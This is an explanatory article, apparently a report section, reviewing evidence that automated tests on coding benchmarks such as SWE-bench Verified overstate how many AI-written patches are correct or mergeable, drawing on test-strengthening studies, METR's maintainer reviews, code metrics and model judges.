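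A patch can differ from the human fix without being wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the behaviour the user wanted wasn't clear from the issue. One of these concerned a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, when a user tried to save figures in a certain format. Both fixes stop the crash, but after reloading, an attribute called `canvas` is still available with the human fix and empty with the agent's, and it wasn't clear from the issue whether that matters.

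From the 22 clear errors, Wang and colleagues estimate the share of all passing patches that are wrong. They assume that the sample is representative, and they add 23 patches that the developers' tests had caught but PatchDiff had not:

(260 × 22/77 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11%

They estimate that this inflated the agents' scores by a little over 6 points. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would put the share of wrong patches at 31% instead of 11%. The 11% covers only patches that a careful reader can show to be wrong from the issue and the code. A maintainer who knew what behaviour the project needed might reject many more.

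Yu and colleagues counted errors by a stricter standard and found fewer. Their program, UTBoost, uses GPT-4o to decide where a project's tests need additions and to write them, then runs the new tests on both the human fix and the agent's patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

They found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests that had passed the earlier screening by three developers. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. Including the parser errors, 169 patches had wrongly passed in Verified and another 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset.

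The effect on the scores was small. Amazon's agent, then in first place on Verified, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the runner-up, devlo, fell from 54.2% to 53.6%. The changes still produced a tie for first place, and 11 of the 45 entries changed rank. UTBoost needs at least one passing patch to compare with the human fix, so it couldn't examine tasks where no agent's patch had passed, but those tasks had no false positives.

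*SWE-ABS* (2026) went much further than earlier work, using a two-stage method. The first stage finds code that matters to the fix but that no test exercises, and writes tests for it. The second generates deliberately wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, the stronger tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 submissions to Verified, and all 30 changed rank. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* gives the count as 2,184 of 11,041, which would lower the average score by about 15 percentage points across 30 submissions of 500 tasks each.

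Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. As VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes it, the company drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and asked a language model whether each patch really solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. (Datacurve's own website rounds these to 8% and 25%.)

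Datacurve's audit has the advantage of random selection over OpenAI's audits, and it also found more good work rejected than bad work accepted. But Datacurve published it to introduce its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. The audit also compared the test results with a model's opinion rather than expert labels, so some of the errors it counted may be the model's. I'd also be careful with the 24%, because the website's summary gives no denominator. VentureBeat presents it as a share of correct patches, but the result would be much worse if it were a share of all graded patches.

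The studies differ too much for their results to form a trend.

| Study | Benchmark | What counted as a wrong pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Failing any of the project's functional tests | 7.8% of passing patches |
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | The same, or clearly wrong on inspection | About 11% of passing patches (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Failing new tests that two researchers had reviewed | 15.7% of passing patches on 26 weak tasks |
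| *SWE-ABS* | SWE-bench Verified | Failing the strengthened tests | About 20% of passing patches |
| Datacurve | SWE-Bench Pro | A language model's judgement | 8.5%, denominator uncertain |

All of them use functional correctness as the standard. None asked a maintainer whether they would merge the code.

### When stopping the crash is the whole test

Security benchmarks often use a much weaker grader than SWE-bench. They run the patched program on an input known to crash the original (a proof of concept) and check whether it still crashes. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a benchmark of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs that is graded this way. But it also warns that a passing patch may only suppress that one crash, or that the agent may have memorized the developers' fix.

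Le and colleagues, at Northwestern University, measured how much this kind of grader misses. They collected 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and graded each patch in four steps:

1. The program has to build with the patch applied.
2. The crashing input must not cause a vulnerability-related crash in any of ten runs.
3. The project's existing tests must pass.
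4. The tests that the maintainers added with their own fix must pass.

A bug in PHP, a programming language, shows what the fourth step adds. The function `range()` crashed on `range(9.9, [])` because PHP wrongly treated a mixture of types as text. The maintainers corrected the check. A more defensive patch could raise an error whenever one of the inputs isn't text, which also prevents the crash and passes all the existing tests. But it breaks calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept, and only the maintainers' new test reveals this.

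The researchers ran three Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.7.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they were little help in telling the patches apart.

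The crash check was also more sensitive to how the researchers set up the task. When they told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C/C++ projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, while the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. When they showed it the crashing input for the Go bugs as readable source code, the share of crashes stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, and the share of patches passing the maintainers' tests rose from 41.9% to 48.4%.

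In Le and colleagues' results, the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 points between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, while the crash figure rose by 12.5. The gap between the two is still large, but it narrowed. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that newer models are getting better at suppressing symptoms but not at writing patches that satisfy the maintainers' tests. With 112 bugs and one run per model, each of these percentages is also uncertain by several points.

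The 60.7% is also an unreliable measure of the share of good patches, because the maintainers' tests came from the pull request that fixed the bug, as SWE-bench's hidden tests do, and can be too strict in the same ways. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests may be too narrow. Some of the 33 patches that failed may be good fixes, and some of the 68 that passed may have faults that no test covers. The study is strong evidence that a crash check is too lenient, but it doesn't establish how many of the patches a maintainer would accept.

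### What better tests can and can't repair

Many of these errors have simple fixes. A benchmark can run the whole test suite, repair its parsers, restore the test files before grading, and add tests for inputs that the developer didn't think of. When a test requires something that the prompt doesn't mention, the benchmark's developers can add the requirement to the prompt or drop it from the test. FrontierCode instead tries tests that adapt to the submitted code.

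Adding tests is risky because someone has to decide what the correct output is. The usual shortcut is to run the human fix and treat its behavior as correct. Of the 77 patches in PatchDiff's results that behaved differently from the human fix, the researchers could show only 22 to be wrong. A benchmark that turned every difference into a test would have failed all 77.

SWE-ABS's developers tried to avoid this problem but still ran into it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that they inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found 53 in which the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the human fix, and revised or removed those tests. The 20% rejection rate comes from the revised suite, but it is still only as reliable as the remaining tests.

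The undecided patches are a harder problem because no test can settle whether Matplotlib's `canvas` should survive reloading until someone decides what the project needs. A maintainer could answer in a sentence, and the benchmark could then test for that behavior. Without that answer, a stricter test would impose the choice one developer happened to make.

Two patches that produce the same results for every input will pass and fail the same behavioural tests, even if one is clear and the other is full of duplicated code. More tests of Claude 2's HuberRegressor patch, for example, would not have revealed its redundant conversion code. Maintainers sometimes reject patches for reasons like this, so even with perfect tests, some passing patches would not be mergeable.

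Some projects test a few properties of the code itself. Wang and colleagues found developers' tests that check for stray spaces at the ends of lines, and excluded them because they were studying functional correctness. Such a test is easy to write because the rule is simple and applies everywhere, but a test for whether a new helper function was needed is much harder to write.

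## What maintainers say about patches that pass the tests

Better tests catch more broken patches, but they can't measure how many working patches a maintainer would reject. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied this twice. In 2025 its own staff judged 15 patches against two projects' standards, and in 2026 it paid maintainers to review several hundred.

### A pilot with 18 tasks

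METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested an AI agent on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript standard library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues had been part of METR's trial of AI tools with experienced developers. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and attempted the issues without seeing the human developers' tests.

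The agent passed those tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, one per task, and asked whether each could go into the project without substantial extra work. They found none of the 15 mergeable, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem found in review | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
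|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Four passing patches are too few for a reliable rate. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, all four would still turn out unmergeable one time in 16. The table is more useful for showing what kinds of problem the patches had. Passing patches lacked tests and documentation about as often as failing ones, so passing the hidden tests gave little indication of whether a patch included either. All 15 patches had at least three of the five problems, so even a project with no testing requirement would have had reason to refuse them all.

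In one task, an agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though the computer stores it as several. The agent's code has a branch for text with zero characters, but that branch can never run because the line above it adds one to the count. No test of the function's output can detect this, but a careful reviewer would ask for the branch to be removed.

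METR's staff estimated that a passing patch needed 26 minutes of repair on average, and at least 15. The average is about a third of the time maintainers took to do a task from scratch, so an unmergeable patch may still be worth having. METR calls these estimates very rough. The reviewers were not maintainers of the two projects, they knew that an agent had written the code, and they judged the repair time by comparing the patch with the human solution. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict rules, and a smaller project might have accepted some of the patches.

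### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR's March 2026 study used real maintainers and many more patches. METR recruited four maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' pass rates on those 95 were close to their rates on the whole benchmark.

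The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. They also reviewed 47 randomly chosen human reference patches.

Each patch appeared as a pull request in a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the pull requests, but not which ones. The maintainers could either accept a patch or request changes and give their main reason. They also estimated how far each patch had come towards being mergeable.

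METR asked them to review as they would in real life, with two exceptions:

- They had no continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project normally runs on every pull request, because these no longer work on such old versions of the code. METR told them instead that the patches had passed a grader built from tests.
- They ignored missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write good ones.

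The second exception favours the agents, as does METR's removal of leftover debugging files. The effect of the first is harder to guess. Not having test results may make reviewers more cautious, but being assured that a patch has passed may make them look less hard for bugs.

Maintainers' standards could also have changed as they saw several models' fixes for the same issue. METR therefore sent out the patches in waves, with at most one patch per issue in each, and checked whether acceptance changed between waves. It found no sign that it did, since the estimated rise of 1.6 percentage points per wave was smaller than its standard error of 3.7.

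Averaged over the five models, the share of tasks solved was 34.9 percentage points higher when judged by the hidden tests than when judged by the maintainers. METR's headline gap is 24.2 points, after adjusting for how the maintainers judged the human patches. Both gaps are many times their standard errors of 2.2 and 2.7 points.

### What the human patches are for

The projects had merged all 47 human patches years earlier, yet METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A perfect agent could therefore hardly expect 100% from these reviewers, and METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For a model with 34% of its attempts accepted:

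adjusted score = 34% / 68% = 50%

The hidden tests pass every human patch, so the automated scores stay as they are.

The two gaps together reveal the averages behind them. If maintainers accepted a share *m* of all attempts, the adjustment raises it to *m* / 0.68, and this increase must equal the difference between the gaps:

*m* / 0.68 − *m* = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so *m* ≈ 23%

About 58% of the patches passed the tests, 34.9 points more than the roughly 23% that maintainers accepted. Maintainers therefore refused roughly 60% of the patches that passed, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR's summary that maintainers would not merge roughly half is based on the adjusted figures.

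A manager who wants to know how many patches maintainers will accept on the first attempt needs the unadjusted figure. The adjusted figure is better for comparing the agents' patches with human work that the same reviewers judged.

The 68% is an estimate from a small sample, 32 patches out of 47. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or about 6.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. The adjusted score in the example could therefore be anywhere from 34 / 81 to 34 / 55, or about 42% to 62%. METR acknowledges that its confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. Over the same range, the 24.2-point gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The gap would vanish only if the maintainers had accepted about 40% of human patches, which is well below the interval.

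Dividing by 68% also relies on an assumption about why the maintainers refused human work. METR treats the refusals mostly as noise. Maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which supports this view because it suggests that many refusals were about details. But maintainers may have refused some patches because their standards had risen since the original merge. The human authors also had a real review, with test results and discussion, before their code was merged.

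If the refusals are noise, the noise should sometimes work the other way too, and lead a maintainer to accept a patch that they would refuse on a better day. The division allows only for wrong refusals. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of the truly good patches and 10% of the bad ones. A model with 34% of its work accepted then has a share *t* of good patches that satisfies

0.68 × *t* + 0.10 × (1 − *t*) = 0.34

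and *t* comes out at 41%, not 50%. METR has no estimate of how often its maintainers wrongly accept a patch, so the adjusted scores may be somewhat generous to the models.

### Why the maintainers refused

METR sorts the refusals by the maintainer's main reason. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. Others worked but fell short on code quality, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The first two reasons confirm the previous section's finding, based on stronger tests, that some patches that pass don't work.

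The reasons patches failed varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the share of accepted patches hardly rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models in that area.

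METR also tried a more lenient criterion that counted a passing patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so roughly a third of the original gap came from patches that were nearly finished.

The gap appears in all three projects, but its size varies a lot.

| Project | Reviewers | Adjusted gap, in points (standard error) | Change in the gap per year (standard error) |
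|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |

Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so there is no way to tell whether pytest has unusually demanding conventions or that maintainer is unusually strict. METR split the scikit-learn patches at random between two maintainers, which spreads their personal standards across the patches but doesn't measure how often they would have disagreed about the same patch. The standard errors account for the limited number of patches, but not for having only four reviewers in total.

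### Patches that failed the tests

The maintainers reviewed few of the patches that had failed the hidden tests. METR counts the unreviewed failures as rejected, which assumes that the grader produces almost no false negatives. METR bases this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues, among which the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%).

METR took these patches from the pilot phase and a secondary check rather than picking them at random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%.

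The 3.7% rate and OpenAI's finding that 16% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted failing patches that a maintainer would have merged. A patch that runs into an unfair test may also have a real bug, or it may work but be too untidy to merge. And where the tests cover work that the issue doesn't mention, a maintainer who knows what the project needed might agree with the tests.

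A rough calculation shows how both findings can hold. Suppose that 16% of METR's 95 tasks are also flawed and that models fail nearly all of them. The five models failed about 42% of tasks, so flawed tasks would account for almost 40% of the failures. Suppose also that half of the failing patches on flawed tasks worked, and that maintainers would accept 40% of those, as they did with patches that passed. Maintainers would then accept 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8% of all failing patches. That is about two in a sample of 27, and METR found that maintainers accepted one.

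False negatives on this scale would not change METR's result much. At 3.7%, they would reduce the adjusted gap from 24 points to about 22, and METR's own correction gives similar results. At 19%, the top of the range, the gap would be about 12. It would nearly disappear only if the false-negative rate were that high and the true acceptance rate for human patches were at the bottom of its range, near 55%. Both errors are unlikely to occur together by chance alone, but METR's samples are too small to rule that out.

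### From percentages to minutes

METR is known for measuring a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR calculated time horizons from both sets of verdicts. SWE-bench Verified includes rough estimates of how long each task takes a person, such as "15 minutes to 1 hour", and METR used the geometric mean of each range (30 minutes for this one). For each model, it fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of task length and found where the curve crosses 50%.

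| Model | Horizon by hidden tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR estimates that automated grading overstates Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% point, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by a factor of about seven. This estimate follows from the same verdicts as the gap in percentage points, which looks far smaller. When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a stricter grader lowers the 50% point a lot. For example, if a model's success rate drops 10 percentage points with each doubling of task length, a grader that is 26 points stricter lowers the 50% point by 2.6 doublings, a factor of about six.

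The individual horizon estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that most of the benchmark's problems would take a human engineer less than an hour, so there is little variation in length for fitting a curve. METR has to extrapolate several of the 50% points because they lie outside the range that the tasks cover well. It also lacked the task weights that its usual method requires. METR is confident that the hidden tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but not that the factor is exactly seven. It draws no conclusions about how fast either horizon is growing, because its 95% confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months.

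### The argument about the trend

Forecasters care whether the gap between automated scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. In METR's adjusted figures, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level (standard error 5.5).

The difference also depends on which models and projects METR includes. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be growing or shrinking quickly. In scikit-learn the gap shrank, as the table of projects shows. METR calls the evidence for slower improvement weak.

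The gap in percentage points can grow even if passing patches are not getting worse. The arithmetic that gave the average scores also gives their yearly growth, which is about 28 points for the hidden tests and 12.5 for the maintainers before adjustment. If maintainers had always accepted 40% of passing patches, the gap would have grown by 60% of 28, or about 17 points a year. METR measured 15.5, which is consistent with models passing more tests every year while maintainers accept about the same fraction of passing patches.

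*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same figures. It sets aside the automated scores and tests which of three shapes best describes the five acceptance rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, or a constant. The test is leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each shape to four of the models, predicts the fifth, repeats this for each model, and averages the squared errors.

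| Shape | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step in late 2024 | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The constant did best and the line did worst, so he concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

The comparison is a reasonable check on METR's line, but five data points are too few to support that conclusion. The shapes differ by less than 1.5 points in typical error. The winning shape, a constant, is also hard to believe because it would mean no progress since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Entropic Thoughts itself suggests a step after that model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only one of the five from before the step, so the level before the step can't be estimated from the other four when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the model being predicted. The line is also at a disadvantage in that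 case, because it must extrapolate back eight months from four models released within seven months of one another.

The test also has little power to detect a realistic improvement. With about 95 tasks per model, each adjusted acceptance rate has a standard error of around 6 points. METR's line rises by about 18 points a year, which implies a gain of about 11 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and chance could easily hide most of a gain that small.

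Others who discussed the reanalysis also objected to its mix of models. The five include Anthropic's mid-sized and largest models and a single model from OpenAI, so differences between companies and product tiers get mixed up with progress over time. GPT-5 scored poorly on code quality, which pulls down the later part of the plot. Within the Sonnet line alone, the horizon based on maintainers' verdicts rises from 2 minutes to 6 and then to 8, although three points are even weaker evidence than five.

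The other objection was that an all-or-nothing verdict hides partial progress. Suppose a mergeable patch must both work and follow the project's conventions, and that the two are independent. If a model's share of working patches rises from 60% to 90% while the share that follows the conventions stays at 30%, the mergeable share rises only from 18% to 27%. Claude Opus 4 fits this pattern, since it moved many patches from failing the tests to failing only on quality. The objection supports the claim that models improved, but it doesn't change how many patches are mergeable.

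The data don't settle the dispute, because they are consistent with maintainers' acceptance of patches growing in proportion to the test scores, growing more slowly, or not growing at all during 2025.

### What METR didn't test

Every agent in the study had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor whose patch is too verbose usually hears about it and fixes it, and an agent might do the same if given the maintainer's comment. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable patches, and it thinks better prompting would probably resolve many of the quality problems. It suggests that a future study compare how long agents and humans take to finish a patch, including review and revision.

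The patches also came from one benchmark and one agent harness. Epoch AI has since updated that harness, and the older runs tend to score lower than model developers report. METR guesses that this affects the automated scores and the maintainers' verdicts roughly equally, but it hasn't checked.

The most important limitation now is the age of the models. The newest model METR tested is older than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools, felt that these two had crossed an "invisible capability line" and could handle much harder coding problems, and many programmers shared that impression. Entropic Thoughts replied that people had made the same claim throughout 2025, and that nobody had measured acceptance by maintainers as carefully for later models.

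As of late 2026, no published study appears to have repeated METR's review with newer models, and FrontierCode's automated scores are not a substitute for such a review. The closest evidence, from studies of particular faults that maintainers complain about, is mixed.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 6,728 passing patches that 18 recent models had written for SWE-bench Verified, undid each block of changes separately, and reran the hidden tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, slightly fewer than in the human patches for the same tasks and better than METR's complaints about verbose code might suggest. But the hidden tests miss a lot of useful behaviour, and when Goel and colleagues added further checks to allow for this, the share of unneeded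 blocks was 4.5 percentage points lower in the human patches than in the agents'.

Their results also suggest that inadequate testing has become less common since METR's 2025 pilot, in which all four passing patches lacked adequate tests. Of the newer patches, 81.5% add or change tests. On a subset of the tasks, the agents' tests caught 68% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the code, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The quality of agents' tests may also have improved. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reports critical faults in 10.3% of the tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models wrote for one project, Quay, and in 3.7% of those by later models. METR told maintainers in its second study to ignore missing tests, so a repeat with the same instructions would not detect this kind of progress.

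*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and an older DeepSeek model with a newer one, on tasks that both models in a pair had solved. The newer models solved more tasks overall, but two programs that scan code for quality problems found no significant difference between their patches and the older models'. With one of these programs, most comparisons were exact ties. That could mean the patches are equally good, or that the program doesn't detect the faults maintainers care about.

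No maintainers judged the patches in these studies. The 18 models that Goel and colleagues tested pass between 64% and 89% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. If maintainers still accepted 40% of passing patches, they would accept about 36% of the best model's first attempts. But the 40% figure comes from models released up to September 2025, and nobody has checked whether it applies to later models.

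## Code metrics and model judges as measures of code quality

For patches that already pass their tests, computing a metric from the code or asking a language model for a review is a cheaper way to judge quality than a maintainer's review.

### What the metrics count

Cyclomatic complexity goes up by one for each branch or loop in a function, however deeply it is nested. Three `if` statements in a row therefore score the same as three nested inside one another (4 in both cases), although the nested version is harder to follow. Cognitive complexity adds more for each level of nesting, so the sequential version scores 3 and the nested version scores 6.

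Patch size is the number of lines added and deleted. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old code into the new, often counted in tokens such as names, operators and brackets. Replacing `break` with `continue` changes one token, but it adds two to the patch size, one deleted line and one added line, the same as rewriting the whole line.

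Duplication is the share of code that repeats code elsewhere in the project. Tools that measure it usually look for matching text or structure, so they would probably miss the redundant code in Claude 2's HuberRegressor patch, which did the same job as existing code without copying it.

None of these metrics has a natural pass mark, because a 60-line patch may be far too long for one bug and about right for another. It is easier to compare two patches for the same bug, or a patch with the smallest one that would have worked.

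### Edit distance and what reviewers prefer

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) made both comparisons possible in *When Models Edit Too Much* by deliberately breaking working code. They put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests. Undoing the bugs is then a known minimal repair. It changes a single token in half the tasks and never touches more than two lines.

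Their main metric is the excess edit distance:

excess = *d*(model's repair, buggy code) − *d*(minimal repair, buggy code)

*d* is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair changes one of them, so its distance is 0.01. If a model's repair has 150 tokens and takes 60 edits to reach, its distance is 60 / 150 = 0.40 and its excess is 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39.

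One of the bugs was an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and added 60, including input checks and code to resample the data. Its version and the one-line fix pass the same five tests.

Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 blinded pairs of passing patches for the same bugs. For each pair, they chose which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code.

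| Agreement (kappa) | Easier to review | More faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance and the developers' majority | 0.897 | 0.939 |
| Added cognitive complexity and the developers' majority | 0.455 | 0.386 |
| The three developers with one another | 0.690 | 0.850 |

The 0.897 corresponds to agreement on 94.8% of the pairs that the developers decided. If the choices were evenly balanced, the 0.455 for complexity would correspond to about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Edit distance agrees with the majority better than the developers agree with each other, partly because a majority of three is more stable than one person's opinion.

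This result is strong, but the question is narrow. Asking which patch is more faithful to the original is close to asking which one changed less, and that favours edit distance. The functions also average only about ten executable lines, and a real issue rarely comes with a known minimal repair. Even here, a large edit isn't always a fault. In a separate audit of 100 passing repairs with high excess, 82.3% of the decidable cases contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

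Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, report a similar result for Java. Edit distance matched human judgements of patches better than simpler measures of patch size did. They were introducing a method for training models to make smaller edits, so they had a stake in the metric. Still, one of their examples shows why small additions matter to a reviewer. A loop over command-line options stopped at the first option it should have skipped. One model fixed the loop and passed the tests, but it also added an unrelated check for empty text, and the reviewer then has to work out why it is there.

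The amount of over-editing also depends on the prompt. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. An edit-distance score therefore partly measures a model's default behaviour, which users can change with one sentence. METR's guess that better prompting would resolve many quality problems looks reasonable, at least for over-editing.

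### When two metrics favour different patches

In the Requests task described earlier, Claude 2's patch was shorter than the human one but added more complexity to an already busy class. Metrics can also give conflicting results for patches that real projects have accepted or refused. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,262 pull requests in which AI agents tried to make open-source software more efficient. One of its metrics is the deleted-line share, the number of deleted lines divided by all changed lines. It is close to 0.5 when a patch rewrites code in place and 0 when it only adds code.

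They compare two fixes by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first replaced separate random-number generators with a shared one. The second added a caching layer around a website's product queries.

| | Shared generator (merged) | Caching layer (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 16 | 8 |
| Lines added and deleted | 32 + 30 = 62 | 48 + 9 = 57 |
| Deleted-line share | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The rejected fix looks better by patch size and number of files, but the merged one, which introduced no new machinery, looks better by share of deleted lines. The fixes went to different projects, and the project owner closed the rejected one without comment, so we don't know whether the extra machinery was the reason.

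Across all the closed pull requests, the deleted-line share was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones. Merged fixes were also smaller, with a median of 90 changed lines against 159. Qi and colleagues then drew 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The merged fix had the higher deleted-line share in 24 pairs and was the smaller of the two in 23, while random guessing would identify the merged fix in 20 on average. A metric can therefore differ clearly between large groups of patches and still be little better than chance for choosing between two of them.

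### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge can consider things that no simple count captures, such as whether a bug needed a new caching layer at all. The procedure has three steps:

1. A program assembles a prompt with the issue and the patch, usually as a diff that shows the changed lines and a few lines around them. It may add a reference patch, a rubric or test results.
2. The prompt asks for a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two patches, often with reasons.
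3. The program extracts the verdict from the answer. It may repeat the question several times and combine the votes.

The conclusions a judgement can support depend on the question the judge is asked. Choosing between two patches doesn't require a fixed standard, but the preferred patch may still be unacceptable. A pass-or-fail judgement requires a threshold, and experts often disagree about where to set it. Scores can show how much patches differ, but someone has to define what each number means.

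Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, use scores with repeated votes. They turned records of developers working with coding agents into a benchmark of 242 tasks, CropChat. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, scores each patch on clarity, design and fit with the repository. A 0 means a defect serious enough to block a merge, a 1 means acceptable, and a 2 means clearly good. The judge does this three times, and a patch passes if it meets two conditions:

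- The median of its three total scores is at least 3 out of 6.
- No single quality receives a 0 in more than one run.

Here is an invented example:

| | Clarity | Design | Repository fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Run 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Run 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The median total of 4 is high enough, but the patch fails because repository fit received a 0 twice. The second condition prevents good marks for clarity from cancelling out a serious fault elsewhere.

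Repeated votes reduce random errors, but they do little about mistakes the model makes every time, because all three votes come from the same model with the same prompt.

### Order, length and a model's own work

Order bias is a model judge's tendency to choose a patch because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge picks the better patch in 60% of pairs regardless of order, and picks whichever comes first in the other 40%. It would be right every time if the better patch always came first, but only 60% of the time if it always came second. With random order, it would be right 80% of the time on average. Randomising the order thus prevents the bias from favouring one side, but leaves noise in the verdicts. Judging each pair in both orders would reveal the problem, since this judge's two verdicts would conflict on 40% of pairs.

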